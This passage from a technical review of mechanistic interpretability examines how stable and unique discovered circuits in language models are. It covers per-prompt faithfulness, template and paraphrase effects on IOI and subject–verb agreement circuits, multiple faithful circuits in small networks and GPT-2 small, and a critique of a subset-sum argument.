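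One soft circuit per subtask is too few to show how much of the disagreement is noise. If two extractions from the same subtask, using fresh prompts, had a correlation of 0.7, then two subtasks with the same underlying scores would also correlate at about 0.7, and would count as different at any higher threshold. Sun observes that every subtask becomes its own family as the threshold approaches 1, and infers that no two have identical circuits, but noise alone would have the same effect. Noise is less likely to explain why the families follow a clear arithmetic pattern, which suggests real differences between the subtasks. Some of these differences could come from the layout of the prompt, such as the position of the plus sign, rather than from the method of addition.

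The second study does include a baseline. Sun gave phi-1.5, a small language model, three sets of Boolean expressions: one using only "not", one using "not" and "and", and one using "not", "and" and "or". For each set, Sun measured how similar the soft circuits were among expressions with parentheses, among those without, and between the two groups. The groups differed significantly in all three sets under a permutation test, which shuffles circuits between groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. Noise affects comparisons within a group as much as those between groups, so it cannot easily explain this difference.

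It is less clear what this difference implies about generalisation. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses never change the answer, so Sun counts the use of different circuits as a failure. Adding parentheses reduced accuracy by 40% and often flipped the model's answer. With "and" or "or", parentheses can change the order of evaluation, so Sun expects different circuits, and accuracy was much less affected. Because the circuits differed in both cases, that difference alone could not have predicted whether accuracy would fall sharply. Sun accepts that more stability is not always better and that its value depends on what is already known about the task. This dependence limits the use of stability as a test of generalisation on unfamiliar tasks.

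In the third study, Sun tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, makes circuits more stable. Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b classified statements about sports as plausible or implausible, such as a claim that a footballer scored a touchdown. Sun randomly divided the dataset into five parts and compared the soft circuits from each. For both models, chain-of-thought prompting increased accuracy and made the circuits significantly more similar.

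Random parts of one dataset contain the same kind of input, however, so any difference between their soft circuits is sampling variation. Sun recognises this and calls the result a measure of variance. The increase in stability could mean that the model reasons more uniformly from one question to the next, or it could come from the longer answers. For answers of several tokens, Sun's metric adds up the effect of an ablation on each token, so a written-out argument probably gives a steadier score than a one-word verdict, even if the model's reasoning is no more consistent. The significance test is also weaker than it looks, because the ten pairs come from only five circuits.

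Extracting each subtask's soft circuit twice, from separate sets of prompts, would show how much the circuits differ through noise alone. Of the three studies, the one on Boolean expressions comes closest to this design.

### Faithfulness on a single prompt

Even when a circuit is faithful on average, its score on an individual prompt can be extremely poor because the formula divides by a model effect close to zero. Let $Q_G$ be the model's effect, the change in the task metric from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and let $Q_{G'}$ be the circuit's. Unfaithfulness, the distance of faithfulness from 1, is then

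$$U=\frac{|Q_{G'}-Q_G|}{|Q_G|}.$$

The following case uses invented logit differences for two prompts and assumes that the metric is zero on both corrupted prompts.

| Prompt | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Near tie | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 10 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt, but its unfaithfulness there is 100 times as high.

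Another possible explanation for the variation in unfaithfulness is that a circuit built from averaged scores suits some prompts better than others. To test this, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, with a target of 826 edges. Unfaithfulness still varied widely. Most prompts from one template had low values, while one prompt's value was about 20.

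Single-prompt unfaithfulness can also dip by chance at a particular circuit size. Wu and colleagues therefore defined a pessimistic version, the worst value at that size or any larger size they tested. By this measure, near-tie prompts still had higher unfaithfulness but smaller raw gaps across the templates for IOI, agreement and Greater-Than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

But the raw gap shrinks more slowly than the model's effect, which Wu and colleagues explain by what they call selective contribution scaling. When one prompt has a stronger effect than another, the extra effect comes mostly from edges that already matter a lot, while the many minor edges change little. Suppose that a circuit contains the ten leading edges and leaves out 1,000 minor ones, each with an absolute score of 0.001. On a strong prompt, where the leading edges score 0.4 each, the circuit holds 80% of the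 total score. On a weak prompt, where they score 0.02 each, it holds only 17%, because the minor edges' scores stay the same.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. On prompts with smaller effects, the scores were spread more evenly over the edges, a circuit of fixed size captured less of the total score, and unfaithfulness was higher. Wu and colleagues did not vary the size of the effect while holding everything else fixed, so the correlations support this explanation but do not rule out others.

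They call this kind of variation largely benign, which is reasonable for the extreme values but too generous if the question is whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Unfaithfulness exaggerates small gaps on near-tie prompts, but a small gap can also change the answer there. If the circuit's logit difference on the near-tie prompt were −0.18 instead of 0.22, the gap would still be 0.20, but the circuit would choose the wrong name.

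The problem also affects how researchers should summarise a whole dataset. Averaging the table's two unfaithfulness values gives 5.05. Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the effects over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model, which gives 0.05. They prefer this partly because discovery methods also add up scores over prompts, so the circuit is evaluated on the same quantity used to select it. But summing first lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the table, the circuit falls short by 0.40 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.20 on the other. Adding the absolute gaps and dividing by the model's total effect gives 0.15, which avoids both the cancellation and the extreme ratio.

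Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusions about unfaithfulness when they averaged edge scores within each template instead of searching on each prompt separately. Their explanation is that prompts built from the same template usually had very similar circuits.

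## Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt changes its structure, sometimes only slightly, whereas filling a template with new names and nouns does not. IOI prompts, for example, come in two name orders. Researchers use A for the person who receives the object and B for the giver, then label each prompt ABBA or BABA by the order of its names, including the answer.

| Name order | Prompt | Answer |
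|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |

Both prompts describe the same event and have the same answer. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attributed to the IOI circuit works the same way on both. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. But a model could also solve the BABA prompt by choosing the second of the two names, which would give the wrong answer on the ABBA prompt. If the model relies partly on cues like this, the two name orders may produce different circuits.

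### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) tests the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts where its algorithm should fail. The DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and discarding repeated names leaves no name to output. The TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each type.

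| Prompt type | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model did worse on the new prompts but still preferred Mary, whose probability relative to John was about 89% on DoubleIO. The original circuit did better than the model, so its faithfulness on TripleIO was 2.59.

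Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the ablation. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John". Mean ablation blocks the matching route from the repeated "Mary", so the circuit can detect only that "John" is repeated. In the full model, head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8), which helps steer attention away from a repeated name, attended about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it attended more than twice as much to "John". The circuit's high score therefore comes from the test procedure and doesn't show how the model solves these prompts.

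They then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges. The DoubleIO circuit needed 10 more edges and the TripleIO circuit needed 20, all from the repeated mentions of Mary. Part of this overlap came from the search method, which started with the original circuit and restored blocked paths. However, they patched the model's other heads and found no important new ones. The new circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.77, so they may still lack some components.

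Name order also mattered here, with both the model and the DoubleIO circuit doing better when Mary came first. Head 2.2 attended mostly to whichever name appeared first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest this helps determine which repeated name the later heads suppress.

### One circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It looks for the causes of each head's attention. A head's raw attention score from token *d* to an earlier token *s* is

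$$a_{ds}=x_d^\top\,\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. Tokens *d* and *s* match strongly if the first has a large component along $u_k$ and the second has a large component along $v_k$. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions.

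When a head attends strongly to a token, ACC++ estimates how much each signal contributes to that attention. It removes the signals one by one, starting with the largest contributor, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended to all of them equally. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's score and works backwards, repeating the procedure for every head it reaches.

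An edge therefore belongs to the circuit because it affects attention, and the circuit may not be able to produce the answer by itself. Franco and colleagues did find that ablating some of the signals changed the model's performance on IOI. The method also stops at MLP blocks, so it doesn't show what caused a block to write a signal.

They ran it on 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings, and kept the circuits for prompts that the model answered correctly. They then calculated the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between every pair of circuits and repeatedly merged the closest groups. In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuits formed one cluster and the BABA circuits another, and neither cluster was clearly divided by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of name order. In Gemma-2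 2B, the circuits separated somewhat by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both orders and wordings.

These clusters show that circuits differ systematically between prompts, but the differences may be small. Franco and colleagues compared Pythia's circuits for a prompt about people "working at" a place and one about people "commuting to" a place, and found them very similar. The second prompt contains an extra "to", and its circuit uses head 4.5 to help distinguish this "to" from the one that introduces the recipient. A small, consistent difference like this can be enough to form separate clusters, even if the model identifies the recipient in much the same way for both prompts.

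The difference in GPT-2 small was more substantial. The researchers chose the most typical circuit from each cluster and compared the signals entering each head. Head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in both circuits. Head 9.9, a name mover, was also in both, but the signals it received at the final "to" had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions.

Labels generated by a language model suggest what these signals do. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark the recipient as the "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to the recipient. In ABBA prompts the recipient comes first, so this cue would select the wrong person. The signals in the ABBA circuit relate to more general patterns of repetition and sentence structure. Head 9.9 copies the right name in both cases but seems to locate it differently.

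This account of the two mechanisms depends on the labels and on one typical circuit from each cluster. The cosine similarities do not depend on the labels. An automated test checked whether each signal's label matched the text that activated the signal, and 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

Franco and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that DoubleIO and TripleIO reuse the same heads. The clusters were generally less distinct when they compared only the components in each circuit, clearer when they included edges, and clearer still when they included the direction of each signal. A circuit can therefore keep the same heads while the information passing between them changes.

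Translating the prompts had a similar effect. For 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, most of the active components were the same in all four languages. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language in mGPT, a multilingual model, but by language and not by name order in Gemma-2 2B. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although this comparison has only six language pairs.

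### Templates with almost no shared edges

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division by template. They used conductance-based EAP to score every edge separately on each of 1,000 prompts from different templates for the same task. For each prompt, they ranked the edges by absolute score and built a circuit. They displayed the rankings with UMAP, which places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

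The circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small were set to a size at which mean unfaithfulness was below 0.2. They fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no edges between groups. Noise in the single-prompt scores would have lowered the overlap within groups too.

Wu and colleagues report that templates affected the circuits for all three of their tasks in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In Greater-Than, where the templates appear to differ only in one digit of the start year, most of the circuits formed a smooth continuum rather than distinct groups. For IOI in GPT-2 small, mean unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph.

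Besides style, the agreement templates also differ in which noun the next verb must agree with. After "The keys from the cabinets", the verb must agree with the first noun, so the model has to carry that noun's number past the second noun. After "The teachers the parents", which could continue as "like are kind", the next verb agrees with the last noun, whose number is already available at the final position. The corrupted prompts therefore change the first noun in some templates and the last noun in others. This difference could explain much of the near-zero overlap, since only some templates require attention heads to move the relevant noun's number to the end of the prompt.

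If circuits depend on templates, steering a model with a circuit found on one template might fail on another. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a transfer test between two agreement prompts. One begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other contrasts "The teachers the parent" with "The teachers the parents". The circuits for the two prompts have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.126. The table gives the probability of verbs with the right grammatical number minus that of verbs with the wrong one.

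| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators… | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers… | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the "senators" prompt favoured the wrong verb form on the "teachers" prompt. Wu and colleagues take this as a warning that steering could have the opposite of its intended effect on an unfamiliar template. But the circuit from the "teachers" prompt still favoured the right form on the "senators" prompt. One pair of prompts is too few to establish how often reversals occur, especially when the noun that determines the verb form is in a different position in each. The test also corrupted every edge outside the circuit, whereas steering normally leaves the rest of the model running.

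Wu and colleagues then asked whether sparse training would make a model use the same circuit for different templates. Most of a sparse model's weights are zero, and earlier work had found that this makes task circuits smaller. They tested sparse models on two Python tasks: closing a string with the matching quotation mark, and choosing what follows "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges.

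In models without limits on activations, reducing nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million increased the mean overlap between templates from 0.31 to 0.34 on quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 on "else" and "elif". Overlap between the two tasks also increased. This could mean that sparse models reuse more edges for unrelated purposes, as Wu and colleagues suggest. But the search also has fewer working edges to choose from in a sparser model, which would raise overlap whatever the circuits compute.

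Sparsity did not increase the overlap between circuits for different templates in a comparison of one dense model and one sparse model with similar test losses. On the quotation mark task, the overlap was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the "else" and "elif" task, it was 0.39 in both.

### Why paraphrased datasets gave similar circuits

Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between agreement templates, while Méloux and colleagues found a mean overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. These results may not conflict, because Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each prompt.

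Suppose that ABBA and BABA prompts each have a circuit of 100 edges, with 40 in common. The circuits for two prompts with different name orders then have a Jaccard index of 40/160, or 0.25. A dataset with equal numbers of both gives an averaged circuit that draws on both sets of edges. A paraphrased dataset with the same balance of name orders could give an almost identical averaged circuit, so the index between the two averaged circuits would be close to 1 even though the circuits of individual prompts often differ.

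The two studies also reworded prompts differently. Wu and colleagues describe almost no overlap between groups on the agreement task, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase prompts for that task. A paraphrase also usually preserves which word determines the answer, while that word can differ between agreement templates.

Circuit size may have contributed, since Méloux and colleagues' circuits were far smaller than most of Wu and colleagues'. If the circuits for different wordings share their strongest edges and differ mainly in weaker ones, small circuits will look more alike. This explanation is uncertain because small circuits are also more sensitive to a single changed edge.

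The figure of 0.799 is therefore evidence that paraphrasing did not greatly change the circuit averaged over a dataset, but not that every prompt in the dataset uses that circuit. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of averaging, researchers need to compare the average circuit for many prompts with one wording to the average circuit for many prompts with another wording.

### Grouping prompts by mechanism

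In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao created 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding (recalling which object is in which box) and sequence completion (continuing a repeated sequence). A variant might add a third person, change an active sentence to a passive one, or replace names with letters. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges.

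Each circuit was tested on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. Transfer counted as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain. The table counts the results for pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Both directions transferred | One direction | Neither direction |
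|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mainly describe that task. The criterion also counts a small loss of faithfulness as a failure if it exceeds the noise. Transfer in only one direction may mean that one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or that the two overlap only partly.

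The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Circuits averaged within a variant overlapped moderately, and the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of whether they would transfer.

Some differences were gradual. In Qwen, the entity-binding circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Circuits for neighbouring positions had an index between 0.60 and 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. This pattern does not suggest an obvious point where one mechanism ends and another begins.

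Searching for one circuit over mixed prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues did this in Llama with addition and entity-binding prompts, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60, respectively. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

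Data-driven Circuit Discovery groups the prompts before searching for circuits, to keep such mechanisms separate. The version that Rai and colleagues tested scores every edge on each prompt and records the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. It compresses each record to 20 numbers, then groups prompts with similar numbers. An ordinary discovery method then finds a circuit for each group. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism and test them by checking which prompts each circuit explains.

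The method separated different tasks well, dividing a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Within a single task, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because their automatic rule created too many groups. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, all the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant.

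Different wordings can produce different edge scores even when the computation is the same, so sorting the variants correctly does not show that the computation differs. The faithfulness tests were less decisive. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly explained different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups also showed a boundary in two pairs. Among the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find clearer structure than random grouping did, so it was most useful where the transfer tests had already found the strongest differences.

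### One task or several computations

Researchers disagree about what these results imply for the idea of a task. Wu and colleagues informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person can answer with a single algorithm. They argue that a model should be able to answer them with one circuit, and that different circuits for different templates are a sign of redundant algorithms. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

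The second conclusion is too strong, because an unlimited number of templates doesn't require an unlimited number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, 30 combinations of name order and wording formed two main clusters, and the agreement templates formed two groups. A few circuits might therefore cover most ways of expressing a task. It is harder to know whether an untested template belongs to a known group, particularly in models such as Gemma-2 2B, where the IOI circuits did not form clean groups.

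Rai and colleagues instead question using task labels to decide what a circuit should explain. They propose that each circuit cover the examples that share a computation, even if people would not call them one task. Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the prompts that engage the same circuit. This would give researchers a practical test for grouping prompts, but it would make the claim that each task has one circuit true by definition. The groups would also depend on the discovery method and on how much overlap counts as "the same", and the gradual changes in entity binding have no natural cut-off.

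Whether the two IOI name orders share a circuit depends on how detailed the circuit diagram is. A diagram of attention heads can include head 9.9 for both orders, while a diagram of signals would show different inputs to it. The head diagram is enough to predict that removing head 9.9 may affect both kinds of prompt. The signal diagram supports a more specific prediction. If the model uses the "second item" signal as Franco and colleagues describe, removing that signal should impair answers to BABA prompts much more than to ABBA prompts.

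## Several faithful circuits in one model

Circuits found on different prompts may differ because the prompts engage different parts of the model. But several circuits can also pass the same test on the same prompts in the same model. This is called non-identifiability, because the criteria give no basis for choosing one circuit over the others. Language models have too many possible circuits to list, so the clearest evidence comes from networks small enough to search completely.

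### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, without the rest of the original network, and found 85 that made no errors. Some of these may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, since the search covered circuits of every size.

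They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates. A neuron's activation is a number, so reading it as "false" or "true" requires choosing a boundary between the two. Suppose a neuron has a low activation when both inputs are true, a medium one when one is true and a high one when neither is. The neuron computes "not both" if the boundary is between low and medium, and "neither" if it is between medium and high. Both readings fit the activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

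These counts overstate the number of different algorithms. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. If A and B are the two neurons before the output gate, the gate computes "not A" in some readings and "B and not A" in others. These gates differ only when A and B are both false, and under some readings of the earlier neurons, that never happens. If readings that agree on every state the network reaches count as one, the 24 readings reduce to six, which still assign different meanings to individual neurons.

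Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. To test a match, they replace one of the algorithm's intermediate values with its value on another input, make the corresponding replacement in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. In the first XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons. In the second network, they tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed. The test therefore rejected most of the candidates but left more than one in each network.

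As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of readings, possibly because each gate then had fewer spare neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers were small enough for them to enumerate the possible circuits there, and 3,209 of these reproduced the network's output. Each could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. These networks are far simpler than a language model, which has many more possible circuits but must also perform many tasks with the same weights.

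### Searching for circuits that avoid each other

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, focusing on sheaves, which are circuits that can perform a task when every other edge contributes zero. Most circuit tests are less strict because the other edges still carry average or corrupted values, which may preserve useful information.

Their search, DiscoGP, trains a mask for every edge, much like Edge Pruning. Each edge *e* has a trainable score $l_e$, and the sigmoid function σ converts this into a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the search is to keep the edge. After finding one sheaf, *R*, they run the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

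$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where *E* is the set of all edges. The search minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and three other terms.

The fidelity term rewards good performance on the task, and the sparsity term favours fewer edges. The completeness term favours sheaves without which the rest of the model does the task poorly. The terms are weighted against each other, so the search may still reuse an edge if leaving it out would make the overall score worse.

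On IOI, this produced one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name higher on every prompt. When either sheaf was removed, the rest of the model was right only about 46% of the time. The two sheaves shared 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041.

Two random sets of the same sizes as these sheaves would share about 46 edges, by the formula used earlier for chance overlap. The sheaves share about twice as many, a difference of more than seven standard deviations, even though the search penalised shared edges. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe this overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds produced sheaves of 897 and 971 edges that shared 292, about 11 times the number expected by chance. The model therefore has faithful circuits with little overlap, but an ordinary search doesn't usually find circuits that differ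 this much.

The two penalised sheaves also share many nodes. Each includes about 70% of the graph's nodes, and the two sets have a Jaccard index of 0.64. Random sets of the same sizes would have an index of about 0.54, so most of this overlap is due to the size of the sets. The sheaves differ mainly in which connections between nodes they keep.

Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for seven grammar datasets and for the Python documentation task. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.051 to 0.110, and accuracy was at least 91% for every sheaf.

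### What twenty sheaves have in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. With the overlap penalty, the IOI sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 sheaves, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

The ratio of 11 shared edges to 7,382 in the union is a poor measure of how much the sheaves overlap, because each additional sheaf can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and their union would contain about 14,300 edges. The sheaves are therefore concentrated in a limited part of the graph. Their intersection fell to 11 edges at the sixteenth sheaf and stayed there for the last four.

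Although those 11 shared edges are a small part of each sheaf, they are enough to do most of the task. With every other edge set to zero, the model outputs the right name more than 90% of the time. In this respect, the result is compatible with the view of Bayat Makou and colleagues that structurally different circuits may reflect one mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods that most researchers use. ACDC normally visits the attention heads in each layer in numerical order, so they shuffled this order and left everything else unchanged. For Edge Pruning, they compared a training objective that rewards matching the full model's output distribution (KL divergence) with one that rewards only the right answer. The table gives their results for IOI.

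| Search | Value on removed edges | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Corrupted | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
| ACDC | Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, full distribution | Corrupted | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, right answer only | Corrupted | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |
| DiscoGP, no overlap penalty | Zero | 987 | 20 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP, overlap penalty | Zero | 929 | 11 | 99.6% |

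The number of shared edges also depends on the number of runs, so the methods are only roughly comparable. When removed edges carried corrupted values, about half of the edges in an average ACDC circuit appeared in every run, whatever the order. For Edge Pruning, the shared portion of an average circuit was 45% under the full-distribution objective and 11% when the objective required only the right answer.

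This difference suggests that the circuit is non-unique partly because the criterion is weak. Many sets of edges can pass an accuracy test, which doesn't measure how strongly a circuit prefers "Mary", but fewer can reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that matching the whole distribution makes the search keep edges that have nothing to do with IOI. Both explanations could be partly right.

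They also ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in their names, and found that the overlap between the resulting circuits fell as they kept more edges. The EAP circuits performed relatively poorly, so this result mainly shows that the search is sensitive to its examples. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has several circuits that work.

### The three-edge circuit

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that could still perform IOI and found a chain of three edges. The first carries the input tokens to the MLP block in layer 0, the second carries that block's output to the value input of head 10.7, and the third carries the head's output to the model's final output. With this chain alone, the model's accuracy at predicting the right name is 86.7%.

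The wiring suggests a possible explanation for how such a small circuit solves IOI without locating either name. No edge reaches the query or key input of head 10.7, so the head has no information that would make it attend to one position more than another. It can only average over the whole prompt, in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. If it has the same effect here, it lowers the score of "John" about twice as much as the score of "Mary", leaving "Mary" ahead.

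Chen and colleagues then removed these edges from the full model while leaving all its other edges in place.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. This is correct for the full model, but the model needs at least two of the edges. The damaged model has an accuracy of 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so it picks the wrong name on most prompts.

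The full model does not depend on the chain, because removing any one of its edges breaks the chain but barely changes accuracy. Removing a second edge lowers accuracy sharply, so this drop must involve other paths that use these edges. For example, the edge from the input to the first MLP block affects every later component that reads from that block. The accuracies do not show which of these paths matter.

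Other tests also suggest that the three edges are important as a group. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the IOI sheaves already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they prohibited all three from the start, DiscoGP found no sheaf with accuracy above 80%. Such a sheaf may still exist, but this search gives no evidence that one does.

Chen and colleagues found sheaves without the three edges when they treated ABBA and BABA prompts as separate tasks. They argue that the edges seem indispensable only because IOI combines the two name orders. These orders also produced separate clusters of circuits in GPT-2 small. But separating them makes the task easier, because a circuit can then succeed by copying the name in a fixed position. A sheaf that works on only one order may not need the three edges because it does not have to work out which name is repeated.

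Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the shared edges can be interpreted as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components". The evidence on mixed IOI prompts fits this interpretation better than it fits the paper's broader claim that the three-edge circuit contains no essential components.

### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several faithful circuits. Suppose three edges add 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference. A circuit with only the first edge has the same effect as a circuit with the other two. A large model has so many possible circuits that some pairs that share few edges should have nearly equal effects.

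The argument begins by treating a circuit as a set of additions to the residual stream. Removing an edge removes its addition, and the proof leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream in a real transformer. It then assumes that each edge has a fixed effect on the logits for a given prompt, whichever other edges are present. If $J_e(x)$ is the effect of edge *e* on prompt *x*, two circuits behave almost identically when

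$$\Big|\sum_{e\in C_1}J_e(x)-\sum_{e\in C_2}J_e(x)\Big|\le\delta$$

for every prompt and every logit, where δ is a small tolerance.

This linearity assumption is most plausible for small changes. It is doubtful for circuits that remove 97% of a model's edges, because a sheaf test changes almost every activation. The three-edge experiment is also evidence against it for removals with large effects. Removing either of two edges alone lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but removing both lowered it by more than 68. This doesn't disprove the assumption, because accuracy is not a linear measure, but it shows that single-edge effects can be very misleading about the effect of removing edges together.

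The next premise concerns counting. The proof divides the possible sums into bins of width δ, so that two circuits in the same bin have nearly the same effect. For circuits of *s* edges, the number of bins is at most

$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^D,$$

where *B* is the largest effect of any edge and *D* is the number of logits to match, added up over all prompts. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin. To guarantee a pair with a Jaccard index of at most τ, the proof requires

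$$\frac{\binom{|E|}{s}}{K}>1+V_\tau.$$

Here $\binom{|E|}{s}$ is the number of possible circuits of *s* edges, and $V_\tau$ is an upper bound on how many of them overlap with a given circuit by more than τ.

The number of bins grows exponentially with *D*, not polynomially as Chen and colleagues say, because *D* is the exponent in their formula. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and the proof matches the logit for each one, so a single prompt gives at least $2^{50{,}257}$ bins. The counting condition cannot hold, because GPT-2 small's edges have only $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subsets.

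The condition is easier to meet when only the logit difference between the two names has to match, because each prompt then adds one number to match instead of 50,257. But for circuits of 1,000 edges with a Jaccard index of at most 0.05, the condition still fails beyond about 75 prompts, even with the loosest possible tolerance.

The last premise is that the model's top logit exceeds every other logit by at least γ. If a circuit changes every logit by less than γ/2, the top prediction stays the same. This step is sound, but it requires each circuit to be close to the full model. The counting argument only shows that two circuits are close to each other, and both could differ from the model in the same way. To fill this gap, Chen and colleagues assume that the circuits' logits are close to the model's, which is already most of the conclusion.

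The theorem therefore explains how several faithful circuits could arise, but doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has them. A model that doesn't meet the theorem's condition could still have several, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The evidence for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small comes from the experiments.

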